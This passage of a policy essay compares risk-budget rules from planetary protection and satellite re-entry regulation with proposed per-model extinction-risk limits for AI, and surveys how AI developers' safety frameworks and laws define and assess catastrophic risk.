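|---|---|---|
| Share of the budget | 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Limit per model if every developer releases 80 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Number of models at 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ each | 176 | 16 |

A smaller developer would have to make each model 11 times safer than its larger rivals' models or release one-eleventh as many. A forecast made at the start would limit how much the smaller companies could grow, even if the shares might seem fair because they matched each company's plans, as COSPAR's were meant to. If a sixth developer joined, its share would have to come from the smaller companies' 12%. The four smaller companies would then get 3 × 10⁻⁸ each, and the two largest would lose nothing.

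NASA's division by type of mission is easier to defend. Suppose 360 of the 400 models are minor updates and 40 have major new abilities. If regulators allowed each update 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the updates would use 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ of the budget and leave about 2 × 10⁻⁸ for each major model, eight times the equal share. Regulators would find it difficult to decide which models were minor, because developers would have a reason to describe a major model as an update if updates faced easier safety tests.

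Dividing the contamination budget among nations works only if the largest contributors to the risk stay within their shares. In *Planetary Contamination II*, Murray, Davies and Eckman (1967) argued that much stricter rules for American spacecraft would be illogical if they made missions more expensive without significantly lowering the overall chance of contamination. They compared the problem to radioactive fallout from nuclear tests, where one nation's policy must take into account what others do.

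This argument is less persuasive for extinction. If a developer cuts its own risk from 0.1% to 0.01% while the others together pose a 1% risk, the total falls only from about 1.1% to 1.01%. But that still means about seven million fewer expected deaths.

COSPAR also had an easier group to coordinate. The National Academies attribute the success of planetary protection partly to the small number of countries flying planetary missions, American leadership and the absence of private missions that raised contamination concerns. Competing AI companies would have more reason to dispute their shares of a risk budget.

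### Whether surviving a risk frees up budget

NASA raised Viking's limit after earlier missions went well. Whether an AI regulator could safely do the same depends on why part of an allocation is left over.

If a developer cancels a model, or shows that it is safer than its limit requires, the permitted risk that was never taken can go to another model without raising the total above 10⁻⁶. Whether risk that people faced and survived still counts against the budget depends on what the limit covers. Suppose the first 200 models used half the budget, 5 × 10⁻⁷, and no catastrophe followed. A limit on the whole period leaves 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the remaining ten years. A limit on future risk alone permits a fresh 10⁻⁶, because the risk already survived doesn't affect what can still happen. Measured from the start, the total risk under this second limit would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

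More frequent resets raise the total further. Every rule in the table keeps the planned future risk at or below 10⁻⁶ each time the regulator sets the budget.

| Carry-over rule | Total over 20 years, judged from the start |
|---|---|
| Survived risk never returns to the budget | 10⁻⁶ |
| The budget resets once, after ten safe years | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The budget resets every year and covers the years left | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
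| The budget resets after every model, and the next may use all of it | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |

With yearly resets, the regulator spreads 10⁻⁶ evenly over the remaining years each time. The first year gets a twentieth, the second a nineteenth, and the last year gets the whole amount. The sum is

10⁻⁶ × (1/20 + 1/19 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁶.

With a reset after every model, the shared budget has become a separate allowance of 10⁻⁶ for each of the 400 models.

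If 10⁻⁶ is the most risk that people would accept for the whole 20 years, the regulator should subtract each risk taken from that limit, even if humanity survived it, and carry over only the unused part. There is a reasonable case for counting only future risk, because people deciding today can affect only what happens next, and banning a useful model can't undo the danger its predecessors posed. But a limit that starts again after each success hardly restricts a long series of gambles.

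COSPAR's wording allowed either reading. Someone estimating in 1972 the chance that Mars would be contaminated by 1988 could leave out a spacecraft that had already missed the planet safely. Even if Viking's entire increase of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ came from past risks that had not led to contamination, it would have raised the permitted total only from 10⁻³ to about 1.06 × 10⁻³.

A safe record can also free up budget by showing that later exposures are less dangerous than previously thought. Harrison and North illustrate this with a tack that lands "heads" or "tails". Someone who knows nothing about the tack, and considers every long-run frequency of heads equally likely, gives the first toss a one-half chance of heads. After nine heads in a row, the chance of a tenth is 10/11. By the same reasoning, the chance of disaster from the next AI model would fall from one-half to one in 402 after 400 safe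 models, which is still about a million times a limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹.

The record also has to be about the same danger. A Mariner spacecraft that flew past Mars without hitting it was evidence of good navigation, but not of whether microbes could grow on Mars or whether Viking's sterilisation would work. As with new bomb designs, a safe record for one AI model is weak evidence about a successor with new abilities.

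Some risks also outlast the mission, since an orbiter can fall onto the planet decades after it finishes its work. In 1971 Exotech Systems examined whether the Mariner craft launched that year could be expected to stay in orbit for 50 years. An AI model might similarly remain dangerous after its developer withdraws it, for instance if someone has stolen a copy. A regulator that returned the model's allocation to the budget at the end of its year in service would stop counting that risk while it continued.

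## Falling satellites: a limit for each object and none for the total

COSPAR set one limit for all missions to Mars and divided it among them. US practice for objects falling out of orbit is to set a separate limit for each object, with no limit for all the objects together.

Most of a satellite burns up when it re-enters the atmosphere, but some pieces can reach the ground. When a satellite or rocket stage re-enters, the risk of a casualty (a death or injury) must be less than 1 in 10,000. The FAA's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023), a report to Congress, traces this limit to a 2001 government guideline.

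To check an object against the limit, engineers estimate which pieces will land with more than 15 joules of energy, enough to injure someone. They then work out the total area within which those pieces would hit a person, and multiply it by the population density beneath the orbit. For most orbits, an area of about seven square metres gives a risk of 1 in 10,000. A rough check with the world's average population density agrees:

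7 m² × 8 × 10⁹ people ÷ 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

The guideline dealt mainly with large objects such as rocket upper stages. About one large object re-enters each week. If each posed the maximum risk the guideline allowed, 52 re-entries a year would cause about one casualty every 190 years, so nobody had much reason to add up the total risk.

### When every object meets the limit

With 1,000 re-entries a year, each at the limit, the expected number of casualties is

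1,000 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.1 a year,

or one every ten years on average. With 10,000 re-entries it is one a year, although every operator still complies.

This problem came up as early as 2000, when a bankruptcy nearly led to the destruction of Iridium, a satellite telephone network. William Ailor, an engineer at the Aerospace Corporation, says NASA estimated the risk of a casualty at 1 in 18,405 for each satellite and 1 in 249 for all 74. Each satellite met the limit, but together they posed 40 times the risk allowed for one object.

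A limit per object also favours splitting one satellite into several. A satellite with a risk of 2 in 10,000 breaks the rule, but an operator can comply by replacing it with two satellites that each have a risk of 1 in 10,000, which makes the public no safer.

US test ranges, where the government launches missiles and rockets, also limit the total risk. Their standard limits the risk to the public to 1 in 10,000 from any single mission and 3 in 1,000 from all missions in a year, so 30 missions at the limit would use up the year's allowance. In 2020, Ailor found no such annual limit for satellite re-entries. A thousand re-entries, each at the limit, would carry 33 times the risk that the ranges allow in a year.

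### The FAA's forecast for 2035

By then companies were planning constellations, fleets of thousands of satellites that work together. Congress asked the FAA how its licensing could deal with the growing risk from debris. The FAA commissioned the technical analysis, *AST-Aerospace OTA Work Plan 2021-1* (2021), from the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government.

The analysis covered 12 large constellations that companies had proposed by March 2021 and assumed that all of them would be fully operating in 2035, with 54,902 satellites in orbit. If operators replaced each satellite at the end of its design life, about 9,800 would re-enter every year, at random points along their orbits. If debris from SpaceX's Starlink satellites survived re-entry, 28,000 hazardous fragments would reach the ground each year and cause an expected 0.6 casualties, or about one every two years.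 The FAA put expected casualties from all falling space hardware in 2021 at 0.072.

The average satellite in this forecast complies with the limit:

0.6 ÷ 9,800 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 16,000.

Yet the total is 200 times what the test ranges allow in a year. At one point the FAA describes 0.61 expected casualties as a 61% chance of a death. But the chance of at least one casualty is lower, 1 − exp(−0.61) or 46%, because some years would have more than one.

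No regulator was responsible for the total risk. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US commercial satellites, assessed each spacecraft separately, and the FAA concluded that this approach "does not account for cumulative risk". An FAA launch licence can cover many launches, but each launch has to meet the same safety criteria however many there are. The environmental review for the same licence does consider the combined effects. Applicants didn't have to tell either agency how many of their satellites would re-enter each year.

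The FAA also explained why an annual limit would be hard to run. Regulators could give out the allowance first come, first served, but late applicants might get nothing. They could split it equally, but then everyone would have to apply at the start of the year. They would also have to decide whether to count a satellite in the year it launches or the year it re-enters, which is hard to predict. When the FCC (2020) sought comments on casualty risk, companies with large constellations preferred a limit for each spacecraft, while other commenters preferred a limit on the total. This is unsurprising, since a limit on the total would mainly restrict large constellations.

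### SpaceX's reply

Starlink accounted for over 85% of the forecast risk. SpaceX called the FAA's claims "preposterous, unjustified and inaccurate" and said its satellites burn up completely (Jones, 2023, *SpaceX counters FAA claims that its reentering Starlink satellites could hurt or kill people*). SpaceNews reported that the company also objected to the analysis's reliance on a 23-year-old NASA study of Iridium satellites, which were not designed to burn up.

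The FAA had already accepted that if SpaceX was right about its satellites, the rise in risk would be "minimal". Without Starlink's 85% share, the forecast falls from 0.6 to about 0.09 casualties a year, close to the 2021 figure. The FAA recommended finding out definitively whether any debris survives.

The evidence at the time gave SpaceX some support. More than 350 Starlink satellites had re-entered, and nobody had reported debris on the ground. If each had dropped three pieces, as the Aerospace Corporation assumed, about 1,000 pieces would have come down, roughly 300 of them on land. But small pieces in remote places can go unnoticed.

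In August 2024 a 2.5 kg piece of aluminium turned up on a farm in Saskatchewan, Canada. SpaceX traced it to a Starlink satellite from a failed launch. Software from NASA and the European Space Agency had predicted that this part would burn up. Starlink later explained that the failure had left the satellites in a very low orbit, where some didn't tumble as usual and so broke up at a lower altitude than predicted. SpaceX corrected its models and now estimates that about 5% of a newer satellite's mass could survive, mostly as tiny fragments of silicon too light to hurt anyone. It also aims re-entries at the open ocean. It puts the risk of a casualty from its latest design below 1 in 100 million per satellite.

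If that figure is right, 9,800 re-entries a year would together cause fewer than 10⁻⁴ expected casualties a year, which is within the limit for a single object. A strict enough limit per unit can therefore keep the total small, as long as the number of units doesn't grow too much.

But the figure depends on the same kind of modelling that missed the aluminium part. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the models are badly wrong and the true risk is the forecast's average of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per satellite. That possibility alone adds 6 × 10⁻⁸ to the estimated risk of each satellite, six times the maximum SpaceX gives. Every satellite of the same design would share this uncertainty.

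### Launches from other countries

The FAA has no authority over satellites that foreign companies launch from outside the United States. It gives the example of a constellation that launches 50 satellites on US-licensed rockets and 50 on foreign ones, where the FAA can't address all 100. When the Aerospace Corporation did its analysis, OneWeb, a competitor of Starlink, was already using Russian Soyuz rockets. The FCC covers part of the gap, since it also reviews US-licensed satellites launched abroad and foreign satellites whose owners want to serve American customers. A foreign constellation that serves only other countries can avoid both agencies.

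The forecast has a gap of its own. The Aerospace Corporation expected FAA-licensed rockets to carry over 90% of large-constellation satellites, but it left out a planned Chinese constellation of 13,000 satellites because too few details were available. If those satellites lasted five years each and re-entered at the limit, they would add

13,000 ÷ 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.26 expected casualties a year,

and no US licensing rule could reduce that.

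The people at risk often live far from the country that approved the launch. A satellite in a tilted orbit passes over many countries, and nobody can predict precisely where an uncontrolled one will come down. In May 2021 a 21-tonne Chinese rocket stage fell near the Maldives. According to the FAA, the populations of China, India, the United States and Indonesia contribute most to the global risk.

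### What regulators have done since

Since a 2019 revision, US government practice has advised programmes to limit the cumulative casualty risk from a large constellation, but it gives no number. The Space Safety Coalition, an industry group, recommends that designers keep the casualty risk from each spacecraft below 1 in 10,000 and evaluate the risk from the whole system each year. It also sets no limit for the total.

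The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century*, a July 2026 order that rewrote the US satellite licensing rules, kept the existing casualty limit. It called specific requirements for large constellations "premature" because neither NASA nor the FCC had clearly defined "large". The 2019 government practice had used a threshold of 100 satellites. Under the new rules, operators certify that they meet the limit and submit a supporting debris plan, but the FCC doesn't have to review the plan before granting a licence.

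ProPublica lists recent cases of falling rocket debris, including a 1,100-pound ring that landed on a village in Kenya. In January 2026 the FAA (2026) withdrew a proposed rule that would have required companies to remove the upper stages of their rockets from orbit within 25 years of launch. The rule would have applied to each stage separately, so it wouldn't have limited the total risk either.

Meanwhile the total risk has risen. In *The risk on the ground and in the airspace* (2026), Pardini and Anselmo estimated the risk from 2,355 uncontrolled re-entries between 2010 and 2024, using each object's mass and orbit. The yearly chance of at least one casualty on the ground was about 2% or less until 2020, and between 5% and 10% in 2024. In three of their four models, the chance over all 15 years was 24 to 28%. These estimates could be wrong by a factor of two or three. They are also lower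 than the FAA's, which was already about 7% for 2021.

These results suggest that full compliance with the limit per object would have made little difference. If all 2,355 objects had been exactly at 1 in 10,000, the chance of a casualty over the 15 years would have been

1 − exp(−0.2355) ≈ 21%,

only slightly below the estimate. The average object was therefore close to the limit, and most of the total came from the number of objects. Pardini and Anselmo want countries to turn the international guidelines into binding rules with clear casualty thresholds. They also recommend steering spacecraft and rocket stages that won't burn up completely into uninhabited areas, which would reduce the total without anyone having to divide a budget.

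SpaceX disposed of 260 Starlink satellites between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX vaporizes 260 Starlink satellites in six months using Earth's atmosphere* (2026). That is still far below the forecast's assumption of more than 8,000 a year. But SpaceX has since proposed a constellation of a million satellites. If each one eventually re-entered with a casualty risk at the limit, the expected number of casualties would be 100. The Secure World Foundation, which works on space policy, said existing measures of compliance weren't designed for constellations of that size.

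### Why the total matters more for AI

There is a reasonable case for leaving the total risk from satellites without a limit. An expected 0.6 casualties a year, spread over eight billion people, is an individual risk of 7.5 × 10⁻¹¹ a year, about 13,000 times lower than the level that British nuclear regulators consider broadly acceptable. The FAA argues that individual risk is a better measure than collective risk here because casualties are so rare. If the total became too high, regulators could still tighten the rules after the first injuries.

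Neither point applies to human extinction, which would kill everyone and leave nobody to tighten the rules. If the only limit on AI risk were per model or per copy, every developer could comply while the total risk grew with the number of models or copies.

A national regulator would also control only part of the total risk. Suppose two of the five developers are in one country and all five pose equal risks. Even if that country eliminated the risk from its own developers, its people would still face 60% of the original total.

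## A one-in-10,000 limit for each new AI model

In a 2024 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone asked what level of risk would justify ending a pause in AI development. Joseph Miller, who supports a pause, suggested an "approximately 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT", given the benefits of AI. GPT is OpenAI's name for its main series of language models. The US limit for falling satellites is also 1 in 10,000, but it applies to the chance of a single casualty rather than the death of everyone.

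This limit is Miller's personal view, given in an online comment, and the number doesn't come from a regulated industry. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Miller guessed that the model carried about that much risk. Miller would have accepted the release if a pause followed, but OpenAI didn't pause.

Miller's main reason was that AI might reduce other threats to humanity. Miller cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. If we count only such catastrophes, a model with a risk of 1 in 10,000 would offset its own risk by cutting the risk from engineered pandemics by 0.3%, or the risk from nuclear war by 10%. But 400 models at the limit, if their risks were independent, would carry a total risk of 3.9%, which is more than Ord's entire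 estimate for engineered pandemics. Miller also thought that curing ageing would be worth some risk, but expected AI to increase the danger from pandemics and other man-made threats before it reduced it.

Another commenter multiplied the limit by eight billion people, got 800,000 expected deaths per model, and called the proposal "wild". Someone else replied, correctly, that any comparison of extinction risks involves huge numbers of lives, but the benefits still have to be of a similar size. A third commenter put the risk from GPT-5 at about 1%, or 100 times Miller's limit.

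People in these debates more often state a tolerance for AI as a whole. One participant in the same discussion would support a pause if the chance of doom from AI were above one in three. The forum post *AI pause can be the best course of action* argues for considering a pause even if the baseline risk is only 5%. If each new model carried an independent 1-in-10,000 risk, the total risk would reach 5% after 513 releases and one in three after about 4,050. A limit per model does not cap the total risk, so it raises the worry in *How reasonable is taking extinction risk* that people who accept one good argument for risking extinction may go on accepting others.

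### What the limit permits

Miller's wording does not specify whether other companies' models get the same allowance or whether every release counts. The table applies four readings to the example industry, assuming that each risk is at the limit and independent of the others.

| One allowance of 1 in 10,000 for each… | Allowances in 20 years | Permitted probability of extinction | Expected deaths |
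|---|---|---|---|
| developer, once | 5 | 0.05% | 4 million |
| yearly generation, shared by all developers | 20 | 0.2% | 16 million |
| developer's yearly generation | 100 | 1.0% | 80 million |
| model | 400 | 3.9% | 314 million |

The phrase "each new GPT" suggests a generation more than an individual release. But OpenAI's competitors build models of similar ability, so it would be odd to give only OpenAI an allowance. Even in the strictest row, the total risk allowed is the same as over 50,000 years at Stuart Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year.

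### How many models and developers there are

The example industry's figure of 20 models a year is invented, but it is close to a published forecast for 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. It includes only notable models, such as those that set records or that other researchers cite heavily. It forecasts about 10 such models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, or about 20 new ones during 2026.

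Epoch AI expects the number of models above the threshold to rise quickly, reaching 235 by 2030 in its main forecast, 61 in a conservative scenario and 528 in an aggressive one. If each model had a risk of 1 in 10,000, the total risk would be 2.3%, 0.6% and 5.1% respectively. The growth comes largely from companies spending more on training, which takes more models past a fixed threshold. The number of notable models of all sizes fell slightly in 2025, to 95, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

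Five developers made more than half of those 95 models: OpenAI (19), Google (12), Alibaba (11), Anthropic (7) and xAI (5). If they continued to release 54 models a year for 20 years, and Miller's one-in-10,000 limit applied to each model, the total permitted probability of extinction would be 10%. However, many of these models are small, and few people would expect a small model to cause extinction.

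Counting only models above a compute threshold excludes small models but includes more companies. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 public models above 10²⁵ operations, the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Twelve developers made them, but 19 came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Epoch AI also found 22 models that might have been above the threshold, but it couldn't be sure because companies often don't publish how much compute they used. Including those models raises the permitted total risk from 0.33% to 0.55%.

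### What counts as one model

OpenAI's releases show how much the definition of a new model matters. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, Epoch AI lists GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, as well as o1 and o3, two models trained to reason at length before answering. A regulator could count one new model after GPT-4 (GPT-5), five with GPT in the name, or seven in all. The permitted risk over the same two and a half years would be 0.01%, 0.05% or 0.07%.

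Epoch AI counts training runs in its forecast. It treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models as one because the company made R1 by training V3 further. Epoch AI acknowledges that some versions made this way "could be significant in their own right".

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also define a model broadly. A model begins with its large pre-training run, the main round of training on huge amounts of data, and includes anything the same developer does to it afterwards, before or after release. The Commission chose this definition because developers constantly compress, combine and retrain their models, which makes it hard to say where one ends and the next begins. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, as Stan reports in *The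 EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

Under this definition, a developer could add major new abilities to a model for years without getting a second risk allowance. That makes a per-model limit stricter if it covers the model's whole life. If regulators checked the risk only at the first release, the definition would let later versions go unchecked. EU law avoids this gap in its own rules by requiring developers of the most advanced models to assess risks continuously.

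The Commission uses a different test when someone else alters a model. The altered version counts as new if its generality, abilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. As a rough guide, that means the alteration used more than a third of the original's training compute. The Commission expects few alterations to be that large at present. But *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes organisations that used far less compute to quickly change what open-weight models could do. Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model because its developer has published its internal numbers.

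Neither way of counting altered copies works well with a limit of 1 in 10,000. If altered copies count as part of the original model, its developer has to keep their combined risk within one allowance without knowing what strangers will do. If each copy counts as a new model, nobody can say how many allowances there will be. Ten altered copies of every model in the example industry would raise the number of allowances to 4,400 and the total permitted risk to 36%.

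This exception is significant. Stanford HAI found that unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release for notable models in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks in October 2026 was only six to seven months behind the best closed models.

Companies never release some of their models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that a company uses internally can still count as being on the market, for example if the company needs it to provide a service to customers. A model used only for research may not count. California also asks for summaries of the catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

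A model can do harm before release, so a limit that applies only to released models leaves part of the extinction risk without a limit. If the example industry had one internal model for every released one, and each model were allowed a one-in-10,000 risk of causing extinction, the total permitted risk would be 7.7%.

### Splitting and merging releases

Suppose a developer trains a model and upgrades it three times during the year. The original and the upgrades each add a risk of 1 in 10,000, so the year's work carries a total risk to the public of 4 in 10,000, or 0.04%. That total is the same however a regulator counts the models, but the developer complies if the four versions count as separate models and reaches four times the limit if they count as one.

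Splitting each of the industry's 400 models into four versions would raise the permitted total from 3.9% to 15%. The total would fall to 1.0% if each developer's four models a year came from a single pre-training run and the regulator counted only those runs, because there would then be 100 allowances.

The limit is harder to evade if it applies to each pre-training run instead of each release. Renaming an upgrade as a new release costs almost nothing, but a second pre-training run may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A regulator could also count every upgrade's added risk toward the original model's limit. If the original model's risk were 6 in 100,000, all its upgrades together could add at most 4 in 100,000, whatever the developer called them.

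Developers can also stay under thresholds based on compute by splitting up the training. Three companies could alter the same model one after another, each using 30% of the original's compute. Together they would add 90%, but none would pass the Commission's rough guide of one-third. California's definition of a frontier model makes this harder for a single developer, because it counts later training toward the original total. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations would pass the state's threshold of 10²⁶ if its developer used another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it.

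### Why successive models aren't independent trials

The 3.9% total is based on 400 models with equal, independent risks. But developers build new models to do more than the old ones, and more capable models may be more dangerous. Suppose there is one generation a year, the first has a risk of 1 in 10,000, and the risk doubles with each later generation.

| Generation | Risk from this generation | Total so far | Total so far if the risk never rises |
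|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 0.31% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 9.9% | 0.10% |
| 12 | 20% | 36% | 0.12% |
| 14 | 82% | 93% | 0.14% |

The doubling would have to stop there, because the fifteenth generation would have a risk above 100%. A regulator who measured each generation correctly would have stopped the second one. The danger is that regulators who can't measure the risk well will come to rely on the first assessment and the safe record since then.

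They could learn very little from that record. The chance of getting through ten generations safely is 99.9% if the risk stays constant and 90% if it doubles with each generation. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would still give doubling a 47% chance after ten safe generations. If the risk is doubling, the eleventh generation would have a 10% chance of killing everyone.

Keeping the total at 0.2% over 20 generations, despite the doubling, would require the first generation's risk to be no more than about two in a billion. The last generation would account for half the total. But safety methods might improve faster than the danger grows. If the risk halved with each generation, starting from one in 10,000, the total would never exceed 2 in 10,000, however many generations followed.

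The total would be lower than 3.9% if models shared flaws. If one unknown fact determined whether all 400 models were safe, the total would be 0.01%. If each developer's methods made its models either all safe or all deadly, and the five developers were independent, it would be 0.05%. Both figures depend on a flaw being equally dangerous in every model, but a flaw could stay harmless until a model became capable enough to act on it. The safe record of earlier models would not reveal such a flaw.

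Miller also doesn't specify how long each model's allowance lasts. The example industry withdraws each model after a year. If models instead stayed in service for five years and each posed a 1-in-10,000 risk every year, the total risk over the 20 years would rise from 3.9% to 16% with no additional releases. A developer can prevent this by shutting down an old model on its own computers, but it can't recall an open-weight model that other people have downloaded.

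## What AI developers' policies and AI laws measure

The main AI developer policies and laws on catastrophic risk set no acceptable probability of a catastrophe. Most company policies instead set thresholds for what a model can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. The laws mostly define what counts as a catastrophe and leave developers to decide how much risk to accept. These rules still need an exposure unit, because someone has to choose whether to assess one model, all of a developer's models or the whole industry.

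### What the companies assess

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the company's models together. Under the current version, in force since July, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers every model available to the public, plus any internal model that Anthropic thinks poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. The company assesses each kind of threat, then the overall risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk.

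Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its conclusions in words rather than numbers. Two of its main claims are about misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low" and that unknown, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". A reader could take "very unlikely" to mean one in 20 or one in a million.

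The length of time each report covers also affects the total risk. Suppose the example industry's five developers each published such a report twice a year, and "low" meant a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction before that developer's next report. Over 20 years there would be 200 reports and, if the risks were independent, an 18% chance of extinction. If the developers reported every three months and kept the same definition of "low", the chance would be 33%.

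OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach, and OpenAI (2026) describes it as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how it meets Californian and European requirements. This second framework sorts models into tiers by ability. For example, a model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningfully more help in making known threats than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but its rules for accepting risk give no probability for those levels.

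OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows such a policy in practice. In August the company announced that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. That finding was about what one model could do, and OpenAI could reach it without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

Google DeepMind also uses levels of ability. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the company linked these levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. The company set no criteria for accepting risks from misalignment because it considered its misalignment levels exploratory.

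The policy that xAI published in August 2025 sets a threshold of more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. This threshold specifies the size of a disaster but not its probability, and Stelling and colleagues found no equivalent threshold for loss of control. xAI removed specific ability thresholds that had appeared in an earlier draft. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber ability.

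### What the laws assess

California's SB-53 defines a catastrophe by its size. OpenAI follows the law's definition and looks for risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A one-in-1,000 chance of an incident that kills 60 people and a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction can both meet this definition, though the first amounts to 0.06 expected deaths and the second to eight million. The definition alone doesn't set a lower acceptable probability for extinction.

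The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Developers are therefore legally bound by what they write, but a company that never states an acceptable probability can't be fined for exceeding one.

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the frameworks must address severe harms such as automated crime and AI-assisted bioweapons, and developers must report critical safety incidents.

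The EU's Code of Practice is a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 4.1, developers set their own criteria for deciding whether the risks from a model are acceptable, and they must add a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin should allow for improvements after the assessment, for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and for safeguards that people find ways around. They report that companies often leave the margin out. A margin is also hard to check unless the limit is a number, such as a probability of 1 in 10,000, which a tenfold margin would lower to 1 in 100,000.

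The Code gives examples of how a developer might express a risk. The developer could call it "moderate" or "critical", rate its probability as unlikely and its impact as high, or give a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. None of these examples includes a time period. If a model stays in service for five years, a 1% chance of disaster could mean 1% over all five years or 1% each year, which is about 4.9% in total.

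The table compares the rules.

| Policy or law | What it assesses | Size of harm | Acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All public models together, and some internal ones | Threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems | None stated |
| OpenAI, own policy | One model | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None stated |
| OpenAI, legal framework | One model and a single incident | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | None stated |
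| Google DeepMind | One model | "Severe harm", undefined | None stated |
| xAI | One system | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion | None stated |
| EU Code of Practice | One model | Varies with the risk | Each developer decides |
| California's SB-53 | A single incident | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | None stated |
| New York's RAISE Act | A developer's safety framework, and incidents | Severe harms | None stated |

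None of these rules limits the risk per year, the usual unit in nuclear safety. They also don't give a probability, so two developers with very different standards could follow the same rule. One might accept a 1% chance of catastrophe from each model, and the other a one-in-a-million chance. If each of the example industry's 20 yearly models carried exactly the accepted risk, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be 18% under the first standard and 1 in 50,000 under the second.

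### How the policies scored

Stelling and colleagues scored the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. A policy scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 50% if it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. One researcher scored three of the groups, a second scored the fourth, and two others checked that the scores were consistent across companies.

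Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company expressed its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, and none described a process for setting a tolerance. Almost all scored zero for justifying departures from other industries' norms. The best scores for tolerance as a whole were 22% for Meta, 16% for OpenAI and 13% for xAI. Meta did well mainly because it scored 75% for describing the outcomes it wanted to prevent, a criterion that didn't require it to give the probability of any outcome.

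The evaluation also calculated that a company copying its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. It could copy a good audit process, but not a numerical risk tolerance, because none of its peers has one.

These scores partly reflect the evaluators' own view of good practice. Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit, helped write both the evaluation and the framework its criteria are based on, and that framework favours numerical limits. Stelling and colleagues call the criteria aspirational and acknowledge that a commitment earns credit under them regardless of its quality. A company could raise its score by promising to keep a risk to one in a million, even if it had no way to measure that risk. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and create false precision.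 Still, when a company states a number, outsiders can ask for the evidence behind it and notice if the number later rises.

The evaluation covered an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, so the 34% doesn't apply to the current one. The current policy requires an assessment of overall risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies usually decide separately whether to accept each kind of risk, and rarely explain how to combine them. A model could therefore pass separate checks for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control even if the three risks together were too high.

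The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses 33 indicators in six areas, covering other safety practices as well as written policies. It ranks Google DeepMind above Meta. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, because they counted only written commitments and Google DeepMind's were vaguer. A good overall grade in the index is therefore weak evidence that a company has set a numerical limit.

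### What "an LLM" may do in a year

Unlike the policies, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* proposes a probability with a severity and a unit of time. Its illustrative limit is a 10% chance per year that "an LLM" (a large language model) enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This could mean 10% for all models combined or 10% for each model.

Suppose 20 models are in service for a year and their risks are independent. If they share the 10% equally, each gets 0.5%. If each gets the full 10%, the chance that at least one of them enables such an attack is

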